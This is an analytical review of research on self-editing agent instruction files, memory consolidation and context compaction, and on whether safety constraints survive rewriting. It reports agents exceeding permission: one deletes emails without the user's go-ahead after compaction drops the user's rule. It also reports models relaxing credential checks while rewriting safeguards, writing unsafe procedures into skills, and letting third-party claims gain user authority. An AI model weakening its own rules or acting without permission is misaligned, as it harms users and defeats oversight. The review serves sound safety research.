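The geometric curve fitted the data best of the five Chakrabarti tried. Instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged, whereas the opposite would be true if editors mainly deleted stale ones. The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other people, which makes sense if authors remember their reasons.

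But the hazard can fall even if nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose a quarter of all instructions are mistakes, which editors find and remove at a steady rate, and the rest are useful, so nobody removes them. As the mistakes are removed, the hazard falls almost geometrically. Chakrabarti tested whether some instructions are more fragile than others, but used a statistical model in which every instruction has some risk of deletion, which excludes this case. The 3.1-commit half-life is an estimate of how quickly the hazard falls, and forgetting is one possible explanation for the fall.

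### Comments that record the reason

A controlled experiment using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly three sentences, gives more direct evidence. Chakrabarti hid these instructions and had an editor rediscover them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the editor and the solver. In each round, the solver did a task with the current instruction file, and code checked two of the hidden instructions. The editor then got a vague complaint, such as "wrong number of sentences", and could add instructions to the file or delete them. It started each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

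In one version, the editor attached a comment to every change. The comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden rule, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later editors read the comments, but code removed them before the file reached the solver.

After 51 rounds, the files averaged 6.6 instructions without comments and 2.2 with them. IFEval's own instructions for the same tasks also averaged 2.2. The files exceeded that reference length by 211.3% without comments and by 1.4% with them. The solver satisfied 44.0% of the hidden rules in both cases.

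A file of the right length didn't necessarily contain the right instructions. The solver satisfied 22.2% of the rules with an empty file and 85.6% with IFEval's original instructions. Both kinds of file achieved only about a third of that gain. Comments prevented clutter but didn't help Haiku 4.5 discover more of the rules.

The content of the comments mattered. In a shorter experiment, editors that saw comments from unrelated tasks kept their files just as short, but the share of rules the solver satisfied was 5.1 percentage points lower than with relevant comments. In another run, replacing the structured comments with free-form notes eliminated almost all of the reduction in length.

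Stronger editors accumulated more. The table shows results after 15 rounds, with the same solver throughout. The figures with comments come from adding the reported differences to the figures without comments.

| Editor | Excess size, no comments (%) | Excess size, comments (%) | Rules satisfied, no comments (%) | Rules satisfied, comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | −3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
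| Claude Sonnet 5 | 207 | 18 | 38.5 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 572 | 221 | 45.3 | 53.6 |

Comments removed the most instructions from Opus 5's files, but those files were still more than three times as long as the reference. The near-perfect result with Haiku 4.5 didn't carry over to Opus 5, the strongest editor in the test. But Opus 5 found more of the hidden rules when it had comments, so some of its extra instructions may have been useful.

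Chakrabarti also compared comments with versions of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet adapted to binding instructions. On WildIFEval, a set of real user requests, the ACE-style files were 95.7% too long after six rounds, even though that method removes duplicates. The files from Dynamic Cheatsheet, the method behind the AppWorld collapse, were 305.7% too long, and the files with comments were 14.5% too long. However, the solver did no worse with Dynamic Cheatsheet's long files, satisfying 48.8% of the requests, compared with 47.8% with the commented files.

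The IFEval files were tiny, the 51-round experiment ran only once, and the hidden rules applied to every task. A real file may include a rule that matters once in a hundred tasks, and a recorded reason would help an editor decide whether to keep it. For example, the office agent's tip is to book third-floor rooms through reception because the calendar does not show them. If the calendar later includes the third floor, an editor can see that the tip is obsolete. Most real instructions don't give a reason, and only 0.9% of those in the repositories contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

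### What a long file costs

A longer file gives the solver more chances to break a rule. If a model follows each relevant instruction 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them in 68% of tasks with 39 instructions and 27% of tasks with 131. In practice, the rate for each instruction can also fall as the file grows. Chakrabarti cites two benchmarks, FollowBench (2024) and WildIFEval (2026), on which models followed instructions less well as the number of requirements grew. According to Claude Code's documentation, Claude also follows longer instruction files less reliably.

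The requirements in these benchmarks all apply to a single response. But most lines in a repository's instruction file are irrelevant to the task at hand, and the evidence for such files is less clear. Chakrabarti took 11 real files that had gone through a mass rewrite and gave Haiku 4.5 coding tasks from the same repositories, with four versions of each file. Two other models judged whether Haiku followed the instructions that had survived the rewrite.

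| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mass rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1 |
| After the mass rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5 |
| Original pruned by Claude Sonnet 5, no comments | 104.7 | 37.6 |
| Original pruned by Claude Sonnet 5, with comments | 92.4 | 44.2 |

Length was probably not the main problem, because the rewritten file scored lowest even though it contained every instruction the judges scored and about a quarter as many in total. The original file had an unfair advantage, since Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which Haiku 4.5 had followed at least one instruction with that file. The version pruned with comments had no such direct advantage, but it still beat the much shorter rewritten file by 6.7 points. (The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is this gap as a percentage of the rewritten file's score.) The extra instructions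 may have given Haiku 4.5 useful information about the project.

The number of instructions that apply at once probably matters more than the total in the file. Reading a long file takes time and tokens, but an instruction file can also save both. Chakrabarti cites a 2026 study in which coding agents worked faster and wrote fewer tokens in repositories that had an AGENTS.md file.

### Entries that used to be right

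An instruction can become wrong without any change to its wording. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI in education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and the tool left it out for months. It never reported an error, and the only sign of the problem was that colleagues kept sending Illingworth papers the tool should have found.

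*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm outdated entries can do. A simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks and could store what had worked. Keeping every entry worked well until the right tool changed without warning partway through. During this reversal, an agent that kept every entry succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

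Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help either. That version of the memory also scored 21.0%, because it stored a new entry only after a success, and an agent that keeps following the old entry rarely succeeds. The researchers' own system, TEPA, scored 95.0%. It counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts an entry, and moves contradicted entries to an archive that the agent doesn't normally read.

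Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when such a memory does more harm than good:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that it follows the entry, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If an agent retrieves outdated entries on half its tasks and follows them 60% of the time, the correct entries have to raise its success rate by at least 30 percentage points to offset the loss.

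The reversal test used a fixed program in place of a language model. A language model might stop following an entry that keeps failing, so η could be lower. But outdated facts do mislead language models. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the memory kept superseded facts and 89.0% when new facts replaced them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a paired test on 74 questions, presumably with and without the obsolete facts in view. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly in one condition and 33 in the other, while the newer Qwen3 answered 74 and 65.

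Counting successes and failures can be a slow way to find outdated entries. TEPA estimates an entry's reliability as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), where s and f are the numbers of supporting and contradicting observations, and retires the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3. An entry with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions to be retired. TEPA therefore also checks the most recent outcomes, so that a few failures in a row can be enough to retire an entry.

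ACE's counters have no such check. *Many Steps into One* (2026) treats them as a running score that rises with each success and falls with each failure. If an entry starts to fail with probability q, its score drops by 2q − 1 per use on average. An entry with 100 more successes than failures that now fails three quarters of the time would take about 200 more uses to lose that lead. If an entry fails less than half the time, its score tends to keep rising. An entry that now fails a quarter of the time has at least a 50% chance of never being removed under ACE's rule, and at least an 89% chance under ExpeL's similar rule.

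A language model can look for outdated entries directly, but it may also delete entries that are still needed. In *StaleBench* (2026), an editor model checked the most similar old entries whenever a new fact arrived. The agent later answered 98.0% of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 was the editor, but only 80.7% when the editor was a smaller model that deleted facts that were still needed. With GLM-4.6, accuracy fell to 81.3% when new facts used a shortened name, because the search didn't find the old entry under the full name.

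In their survey, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

### Anthropic's Pokémon players

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on November 6, includes a comparison of two Claude models playing *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which badges mark progress. Each model had a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the research, gives these totals after about 10,000 steps:

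| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | nearly 1,000,000 | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Other accounts give nine files for Fable 5 because they leave out a top-level file with its current goals and its rules for using the memory.

The players were different models, released more than a year apart, and Anthropic described only one run of each. Fable 5 would probably have won more badges no matter what notes it kept, so the comparison can't show how much the smaller memory helped.

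Notes can get in the way of the task. Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item and character, and the game kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, Sonnet 3.7 eventually began a fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what the screen didn't show, such as plans and strategies it had tested, so it left out its money and its position on the map.

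Another test compared runs that started from the same notes and differed only in whether Claude checked them. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side. It therefore thought it had already crossed, fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had Claude compare the notes with the full record of the session, a process it calls "dreaming". Claude found and corrected the mistake, and in the new run it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The note had been wrong from the start, but the same check could catch one that had gone out of date, if the record covers the change.

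Simple limits on what to record worked less well. Anthropic tested Claude on a series of database questions and let it take notes between them. When told to record only failures, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory.

Dreaming can also produce too much text. In one test, Claude turned ten documents into 68 linked pages, which together were 1.77 times the size of the originals. A large collection was still useful when Claude could look up the pages it needed. For a company archive of about 350,000 files, Anthropic increased the number of dreaming sessions from 2 to 128, and Claude's score on 25 questions, answered using only the pages it had written, rose from 13% to 48%. Anthropic also uses dreaming to keep the notes that Claude reads at the start of every session short.

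## Whether safety rules are lost sooner than task knowledge

One of the 20 entries in the office agent's playbook is a constraint, and the other 19 are task tips. An editor that dropped one entry at random would pick the constraint 5% of the time. Models may drop constraints more often than that, because a rule such as "Never send a payment without the user's confirmation" doesn't help the agent finish a task.

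### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers would need pairs of lines that differ only in whether they are safety rules or task tips. They could pair the payment rule with "Never send a payment without the invoice number". The two lines start the same way and are almost equally long, but the second is a task tip, because a supplier will complain if the agent ignores it. Half of the test playbooks would have the safety rule near the top and the tip near the bottom, and the other half would swap them, since position can affect what a model keeps.

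The same judge would then check, for both lines, whether an agent that reads only the new version would still know to do what the line says. A stricter test for one kind of line would make that kind appear to be lost sooner, even if both were lost at the same rate.

The editor should also be free to leave the file at its current length. If it has to halve the file, it may drop a line only because it ran out of room. And the rewriting has to continue for many updates, each with a new experience, as it would in a working agent.

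No published study appears to have tracked both constraints and task tips while a model repeatedly rewrites its own playbook.

Existing research mostly covers either task knowledge or safety, not both. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) measures how agents lose earlier skills as they update their workflows and memories, but does not cover safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies whether agents that learn from stored experience become less careful. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats as an open question whether a self-modifying agent can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next without human input.

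In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked both usefulness and safety through six updates of an agent's skills (procedures saved for later tasks). They alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and tested 21 combinations of agents and update methods, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe procedures into their skills, and in 15 the agent later caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. The experiment didn't measure whether the skills also lost good instructions.

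The closest experiment to the missing test is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), which gave six models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, an empty system prompt. Each model could rewrite the prompt, try it out in conversations and decide when to stop. In 22 of 54 runs, a rewrite removed all the vocabulary for at least one of four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight, and the cuts included the words for helpfulness and uncertainty.

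Stroganov doesn't report a separate loss rate for safety, but safety was among the values that models most often added in later versions. The models chose everything in the prompts, so the experiment can't show what happens to a rule that someone else put there.

### Shortening real instruction files

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) report the closest measurements on real instruction files in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. They collected files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from public code repositories and classified the content by type. The types include constraints (one of their examples is "Never prescribe contraindicated drugs") and procedures, which are step-by-step instructions such as build commands.

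Four models then shortened 20 of these file sets to a fixed share of their original length, with instructions to keep every safety rule and procedural command word for word. The table shows the percentage of each type that remained.

| Model | Constraints, 50% length | Procedures, 50% length | Constraints, 25% length | Procedures, 25% length | Constraints, 10% length | Procedures, 10% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
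| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 83 | 39 | 65 | 24 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 81 | 26 | 68 | 17 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48 | 77 | 29 | 62 | 16 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 80 | 26 | 60 | 14 | 43 |

Every model scored higher on procedures than on constraints at every length. Lack of space can't explain the losses at 50%, because a method that copies both types unchanged kept all the constraints and 92% of the procedures within the same limit.

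The two Claude models kept more procedures than the two GPT models at every length. Sonnet 4.6 also kept the most constraints, by a clear margin at 25% and 10%. Opus 4.7 did not consistently keep more constraints than the small GPT models. With only 20 sets of files, differences of a few points between models mean little.

This was only partly a test of self-editing. The files are standing instructions, but the models compacted them under a hard limit and had no new lesson to add. The results also don't apply to a project's main CLAUDE.md, because Claude Code reloads that file after compaction.

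### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that models summarize safety rules at the same rate as the surrounding text. Their results seem to contradict this, since Sonnet 4.6 lost 47% of the constraints and only 17% of the procedures. But much of that difference may come from how they scored the two types.

Two of the comparison methods used no language model. One kept the first half of the text and the other kept the last half. Almost every line falls in one half or the other, so the two survival rates should add up to about 100%. They do for constraints (50% and 58%, a total of 108%), but for procedures they add up to 162% (82% and 80%).

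Many procedures counted as preserved even though the cut had removed them. The researchers' test looks for an item's key words in the output, and a build command's key words may well appear elsewhere in the file. Some files may also state a procedure twice, in which case the information did survive.

Procedures scored 27 points higher than constraints on average over the two cuts, even though both cuts are made without regard to meaning and so cannot favour one type of line. The average gap for the four language models was only slightly larger, at 31 points.

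It is possible to make a rough correction. Let p be the share of lines that a model really kept, and q the chance that a lost line still counts as preserved. The measured score s is then

s = p + (1 − p) × q

For two cuts that together cover the whole file, the two scores add up to 1 + q. This gives q = 0.62 for procedures and 0.08 for constraints. Solving for p at the 50% length gives these estimates, in percent:

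| Model | Constraints kept | Procedures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 48 | 47 |

After the correction, the two Claude models still lost somewhat more constraints than procedures, but the two GPT models did not. The correction assumes that chance matches are as common in a model's rewrite as in half a file, and it relies on cuts of 50 sets of files, while the models shortened only 20. It is too rough to prove that the models lost both types at the same rate, but it removes most of the evidence of a difference and fits the researchers' statement about equal rates.

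The researchers also cut every model's output to the limit before scoring it. If a model wrote too much and put its rules near the end, the cut removed rules that the model had kept. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute some of the loss to this truncation, since the models mixed the rules in with everything else. The 53% for Sonnet 4.6 therefore reflects both what the model left out and what the researchers cut off. Elsewhere, the paper gives a lower survival range of 19% to 42% after one round at half length, which doesn't match its own table.

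The labels are imperfect too. An instruction to run the tests before merging counts as a procedure, although, like many constraints, it sets a condition the agent must meet first. Some safety rules are worded as facts, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin", which rules out a whole class of drugs without using a word like "never". GPT-5.4 mini recognized all the test rules worded as commands but only 62% of those worded as statements of fact, so a classifier of this kind can mislabel a safety rule as background knowledge.

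Rules worded as facts were also the ones Sonnet 4.6 tended to lose in a medical test. The test used 200 scenarios built around official drug warnings, in which an agent had to either carry out a request or refuse it. Sonnet's summaries preserved 81.0% of the constraints, while cutting the policy short preserved 93.5%. The agent made the right decision in 92.5% of scenarios with Sonnet's summary and 96.5% with the full policy. Summarizing a policy can therefore lose rules that cutting it short would have kept, though how many the cut keeps depends on where the warnings appear.

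### Five rounds of shortening

Zerhoudi and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.6 shorten the files five times in a row, by what they describe as 50% per round. Constraint recall was 53% after the first round and 10% after the fifth. The first round therefore lost 47% of the rules, while later rounds lost an average of about 34% of those remaining.

The paper doesn't say whether each round had to halve the previous round's output or only stay within half the original length. If each round halved the previous output, the final text was about 3% as long as the original (0.5^5), and a constraint was more likely to survive than an average piece of text. If the limit stayed at half the original length, only the first round had to shorten the text, and Sonnet 4.6 lost about four fifths of the remaining constraints in the four rewrites after it.

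The length limit probably stayed the same in all five rounds. The method that copies rules unchanged kept 96% of the constraints through those rounds, but only 80% in a single cut to a tenth of the original length. If the limit had shrunk each round, the final text would have been less than a third as long as the text from that single cut, and could hardly have held 96% of the constraints.

If so, Sonnet's losses resemble those of the household agent whose memory got worse over 200 rewrites but never looked short. But the five-round results cover only constraints, and procedures may have disappeared just as quickly. The results therefore show that rules can disappear under repeated rewriting, but not that they disappear before procedures do.

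### Rules in summarized histories

There is more data on compaction of an agent's working history. The results below are only indirect evidence about playbooks, because a history is usually much longer than an instruction file and is mostly tool output.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers agents on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation. At each compaction, the model's summary replaces the whole history, including that first message. The model is prompted to include constraints that should persist.

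On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Summaries with all three rules | Summaries with none of them | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 80% | 2.73 |

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each summary builds on the one before. That is plausible, but part of the rise comes from the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Opus 4.6 about 5 times, averaged across the study's benchmarks. Late summaries therefore come mostly from the two GPT models, which already dropped more than one rule on average at their first compaction. The overall average would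 rise during a run even if no model's summaries got worse.

The counts are fairly reliable. A researcher checked 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly reached the same conclusions. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked a rule as present and the researcher found it missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher. However, ProgramBench tracks only the three rules and has no matching count for task knowledge.

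Another part of the study does compare the two. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. Each of the 44 included a compaction. They had Claude Sonnet 5 list the instructions users had given before compaction, which came to 269, and then judge whether the next summary preserved each one.

The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall. They lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, which say what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and put the overall loss at 24.5%, but its ratings showed the same contrast between feature requirements and the other two categories.

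This is the best available evidence that constraints disappear sooner, because both kinds of instruction come from the same sessions and are assessed by the same judge. The comparison is still not a fair one, because nobody matched the instructions for position, length or wording, and users may talk more about the features they want than about constraints.

The judge also counts an instruction as preserved if the summary states or clearly implies it, which favours requests for features over restrictions. A progress report that mentions a new export button implies that the user wanted one, but a report of finished work doesn't imply that the agent must leave the login page alone. On ProgramBench, the judge accepted only an explicit statement of the rule, so the loss rates from the two data sets aren't comparable.

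### What changes the survival of a rule

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest survival rates. Its test suite, ConPACT, measures whether side constraints, which are user instructions about how to carry out a task, survive compaction. These include prohibitions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", preferences, and rules about the format of an answer. The researchers inserted one of 15 such instructions into each history and had various models and simpler methods compact it. On average, 17% of the instructions survived.

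Results varied widely around that average. Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long, but GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer ones and kept 98% of the instructions in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Two methods that don't use a language model to summarize kept almost none.

Some of the histories were also artificial. One set joined about 128 unrelated or loosely related chats, with the instruction in the first message, so a summarizer might reasonably have treated it as no longer relevant. But instructions also survived poorly in research sessions that came from a single continuous task. Of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

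Wang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. On one set of agent histories, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the history grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer histories were also compressed more heavily, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of history length from that of compression.

Most methods also kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the history, except in the agent histories.

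Emphasizing a rule by adding "This is an important constraint:" also raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0% on the agent histories with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A comparison between rules and tips that doesn't match their wording may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording.

Among the side constraints, every method lost process instructions most often, while preferences tended to survive relatively well, at rates of up to 36%. Process instructions were also often lost in SWE-chat. But ConPACT has no matched measure of task content, so we can't tell from the 17% whether the compactors lost constraints sooner than everything else.

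Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that rewriting, not shortening, causes the loss of constraints. They cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues, in which agents repaired software equally well whether a model summarized their history or a program replaced old tool outputs with placeholders. But the number of successful repairs doesn't measure whether rules survive. As Salle and colleagues point out, both methods left the original task prompt in place, so neither could lose the rules in it. Shortening alone can also remove rules, as it did when Zerhoudi and colleagues cut instruction files in half.

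### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then does something the rule would have prevented. To test whether this happens, Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100.

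The instruction was still in 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore accounts for much of the harm in this test, but not all. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had also turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete emails.

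Salle and colleagues found weaker effects in ordinary coding work. On two ProgramBench tasks, after excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction, agents broke a missing rule in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Among instructions that became relevant again in the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had lost (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

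The inbox test probably showed a larger effect because the user's instruction was the only remaining safeguard. The task led directly to the forbidden action, and the next message urged the agent to go ahead. Most rules in a coding session forbid things the agent has little reason to do anyway. The office agent's payment rule is closer to the inbox case, since sending the payment is the task.

### Why a summary keeps the goal and loses the rule

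Salle and colleagues attribute their results to what an agent can recover. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can find them in its files. But its files don't contain the rule against using the internet, so once the summary omits that rule, the agent has no other copy.

The performance results fit this account. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, and its scores hardly changed. Either the summaries preserved the task knowledge the model needed, or the model found that knowledge again in its files.

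An agent's ability to recover feature requirements from its files can't explain why the summaries omit the rules. The SWE-chat judge saw only the summaries, not the agents' files, and still found about 94% of the feature requirements. A summarizer that relied on the files would leave out the features and keep the rules, which the agent can't look up.

The researchers' other suggestion, that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, fits the summaries better. The model can continue without the constraints, though not correctly. The prompt explicitly asked for constraints, but this evidently wasn't enough to overcome the tendency, at least in the two GPT models.

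Repetition could produce the same pattern. While an agent builds an export button, the button appears in its plans, edits and test results, so the history mentions it many times before being summarized. If the agent obeys an instruction to leave the login page alone, the history may never mention that page again.

Wang and colleagues found that stating a constraint in several turns improved its survival, although the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions. Even a method that kept only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints from real software projects, partly because agents had restated some of them as they worked. Neither study separates the effect of repetition from the effect of usefulness. To control for repetition, a test could mention a feature and a prohibition once each, at the same point, and then compact the history before the agent acts on either.

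### What carries over to self-edited instructions

Repetition should matter less in a playbook, which usually states each tip and each constraint once. The editor also has much less to read. The median instruction file in Chakrabarti's repositories had 39 instructions, while the histories in ConPACT ran to 100,000 tokens or more, and constraints in ConPACT survived far more often when the history was short. Loss rates from histories therefore probably overstate how much a typical instruction file loses in one rewrite. They may be a better guide for a playbook of 18,000 tokens, like the one that collapsed on AppWorld.

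An editor that updates the playbook in response to a task and its outcome could also favor whatever helps finish the task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls a version of this "safety memory dilution". As with ACE's pruning, a system that ranks its memories by how much they improve performance may gradually drop a rule against running users' code without a sandbox, because the rule looks irrelevant to most requests.

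Recoverability applies most directly here, though it explains what happens after a loss. A coding agent can rediscover a build command in the project's files, and the office agent can relearn its room-booking tip from a failed booking. General safety language may also return, as it did in Stroganov's prompts, because models acquire it in training. But an agent that has lost the rule about confirmation won't relearn it from a successful payment.

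This difference can produce a large gap even if the editor treats both kinds of line alike. Suppose each update removes 2% of the entries present, whatever their kind. The agent relearns a missing tip with a probability of 10% per update and never relearns a missing constraint. The share of tips in the playbook then settles at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 83%

while only 13% of the constraints remain after 100 updates (0.98^100). A researcher who compared the two kinds after a single rewrite would find no difference between them, because the gap comes from the tips that return over the following updates.

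## How a rule can remain in the text and lose its force

A test of constraint recall counts entry 20, "Never send a payment without the user's confirmation", as kept if a judge can still find it in the playbook. The agent may break the rule anyway, as occasionally happened in the inbox test by Wang and colleagues. The table shows four ways the entry could survive an update and still fail to prevent an unconfirmed payment.

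| What changes | What the playbook then contains | How a payment goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifier disappears | "Never send a payment without confirmation." | The agent accepts the supplier's confirmation of the amount. |
| "Must" becomes "should" | "Payments should normally have the user's confirmation." | The agent pays when the user is slow to reply. |
| The source disappears | The original sentence, without its heading "Rules set by the user" | The agent treats the rule as one of its own tips and overrides it. |
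| Other entries crowd it out | The original sentence, among 200 others | The agent never retrieves the rule, or follows "Always pay repeat invoices the same day" instead. |

Comparing the old and new text would reveal a lost qualifier or a softer verb, but not crowding, which leaves the rule's wording intact and changes only what the agent does. The text is also often the only safeguard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the agent's software.

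### Safety checks that a model rewrote

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) provides some evidence on softened wording. The agent in the study worked in AppWorld with notes that held login details for several apps. In some tasks, the note for the app the agent needed held another user's working password. Four written safeguards were meant to prevent misuse: a label naming each note's owner, an instruction to use a credential only if it matched the requester's own, an instruction to check the account after logging in, and a general ban on acting for anyone else.

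In 18 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was asked to make the agent's instructions cheaper and could rewrite them freely. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and usually rewrote the checks inside it. When the researchers tested the rewritten safeguards one at a time, harm was 19 percentage points higher than with the originals. Of the ten accepted edits to safety text, seven relaxed a check.

Asking for cheaper instructions encourages this kind of trimming, and not every playbook editor is asked for them. The edits also raised success on new tasks by about 7.5 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a weaker verb from that of a dropped condition, but it shows that a model can weaken a rule while keeping a version of it in the text.

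### Authority collapse

A memory can also preserve a statement without recording who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. If a user tells the agent "I live in Seattle", the agent may add this to the user's profile. If an outside report mentions the same fact, the agent may note it but should not change the profile. After consolidation, both can become "The user lives in Seattle". The claim may well be true, but the agent can no longer tell whether it has permission to act on the claim.

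Let P(s) be the set of uses that the source s permits, and Q(m) the set that the stored memory m appears to permit. A claim has gained authority it should not have if

Q(m) ⊈ P(s)

meaning that the memory appears to permit at least one use that its source did not.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories from 50 conversations. In each pair, the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not authorize its later use, such as a third-party report, a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta, with each of seven models. Claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the other, GPT-5.5 stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so it could not mislabel them.

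The problem is widespread across the 48 combinations, but not necessarily frequent. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact, and 74.0% never entered memory. About two thirds of the stored claims therefore lost their limits. The average share of unauthorized claims that gained authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because GPT-5.5 stored far fewer of these claims.

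With a neutral prompt, 21.6% of the claims gained authority. The figure rose to 55.8% when the prompt required the model to keep the claim, and fell to 9.9% when the prompt also told the model to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability lies in the underlying models, but the added instruction removed more than four fifths of the errors.

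The researchers also gave agents such memories and a task that called for action. When the memory didn't name its source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorized cases and the required action in 49.4% of the authorized ones. The similar rates are unsurprising, because the agents had almost nothing to tell the cases apart by. More worryingly, they still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases when the memory did name its source. Separate authority labels worked much better than a description in prose.

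In one of the benchmark's seven categories, which is close to the payment case, the model stores a procedure from an outside source as a standing rule. If a supplier's email claims that repeat invoices need no confirmation, the office agent could save that as a rule that overrides entry 20 while leaving its text unchanged. The benchmark doesn't test the reverse, in which the model comes to treat a user's order as a tip, although the same missing information would cause both.

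### Updates absorbed into a summary

New information can lose influence when a model summarizes it. The evidence here comes from summarized working histories rather than instruction files, and from task updates rather than safety rules. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld as both agent and summarizer. At each decision point, they reconstructed several versions of the context, sampled 24 next actions from each, and compared the results with those from the full history.

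Their measure is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, F (with the full history) and G (with the altered context):

TV(F, G) = ½ × Σ |F(a) − G(a)|

where the sum runs over all actions a. The distance is 0 if the agent chooses each action equally often in both contexts and 1 if the choices never overlap. The researchers also corrected it for sampling noise.

| How the agent received the latest steps | Distance from full-history decisions |
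|---|---|
| Word for word, after the previous summary | 0.149 |
| Absorbed into a new summary | 0.233 |
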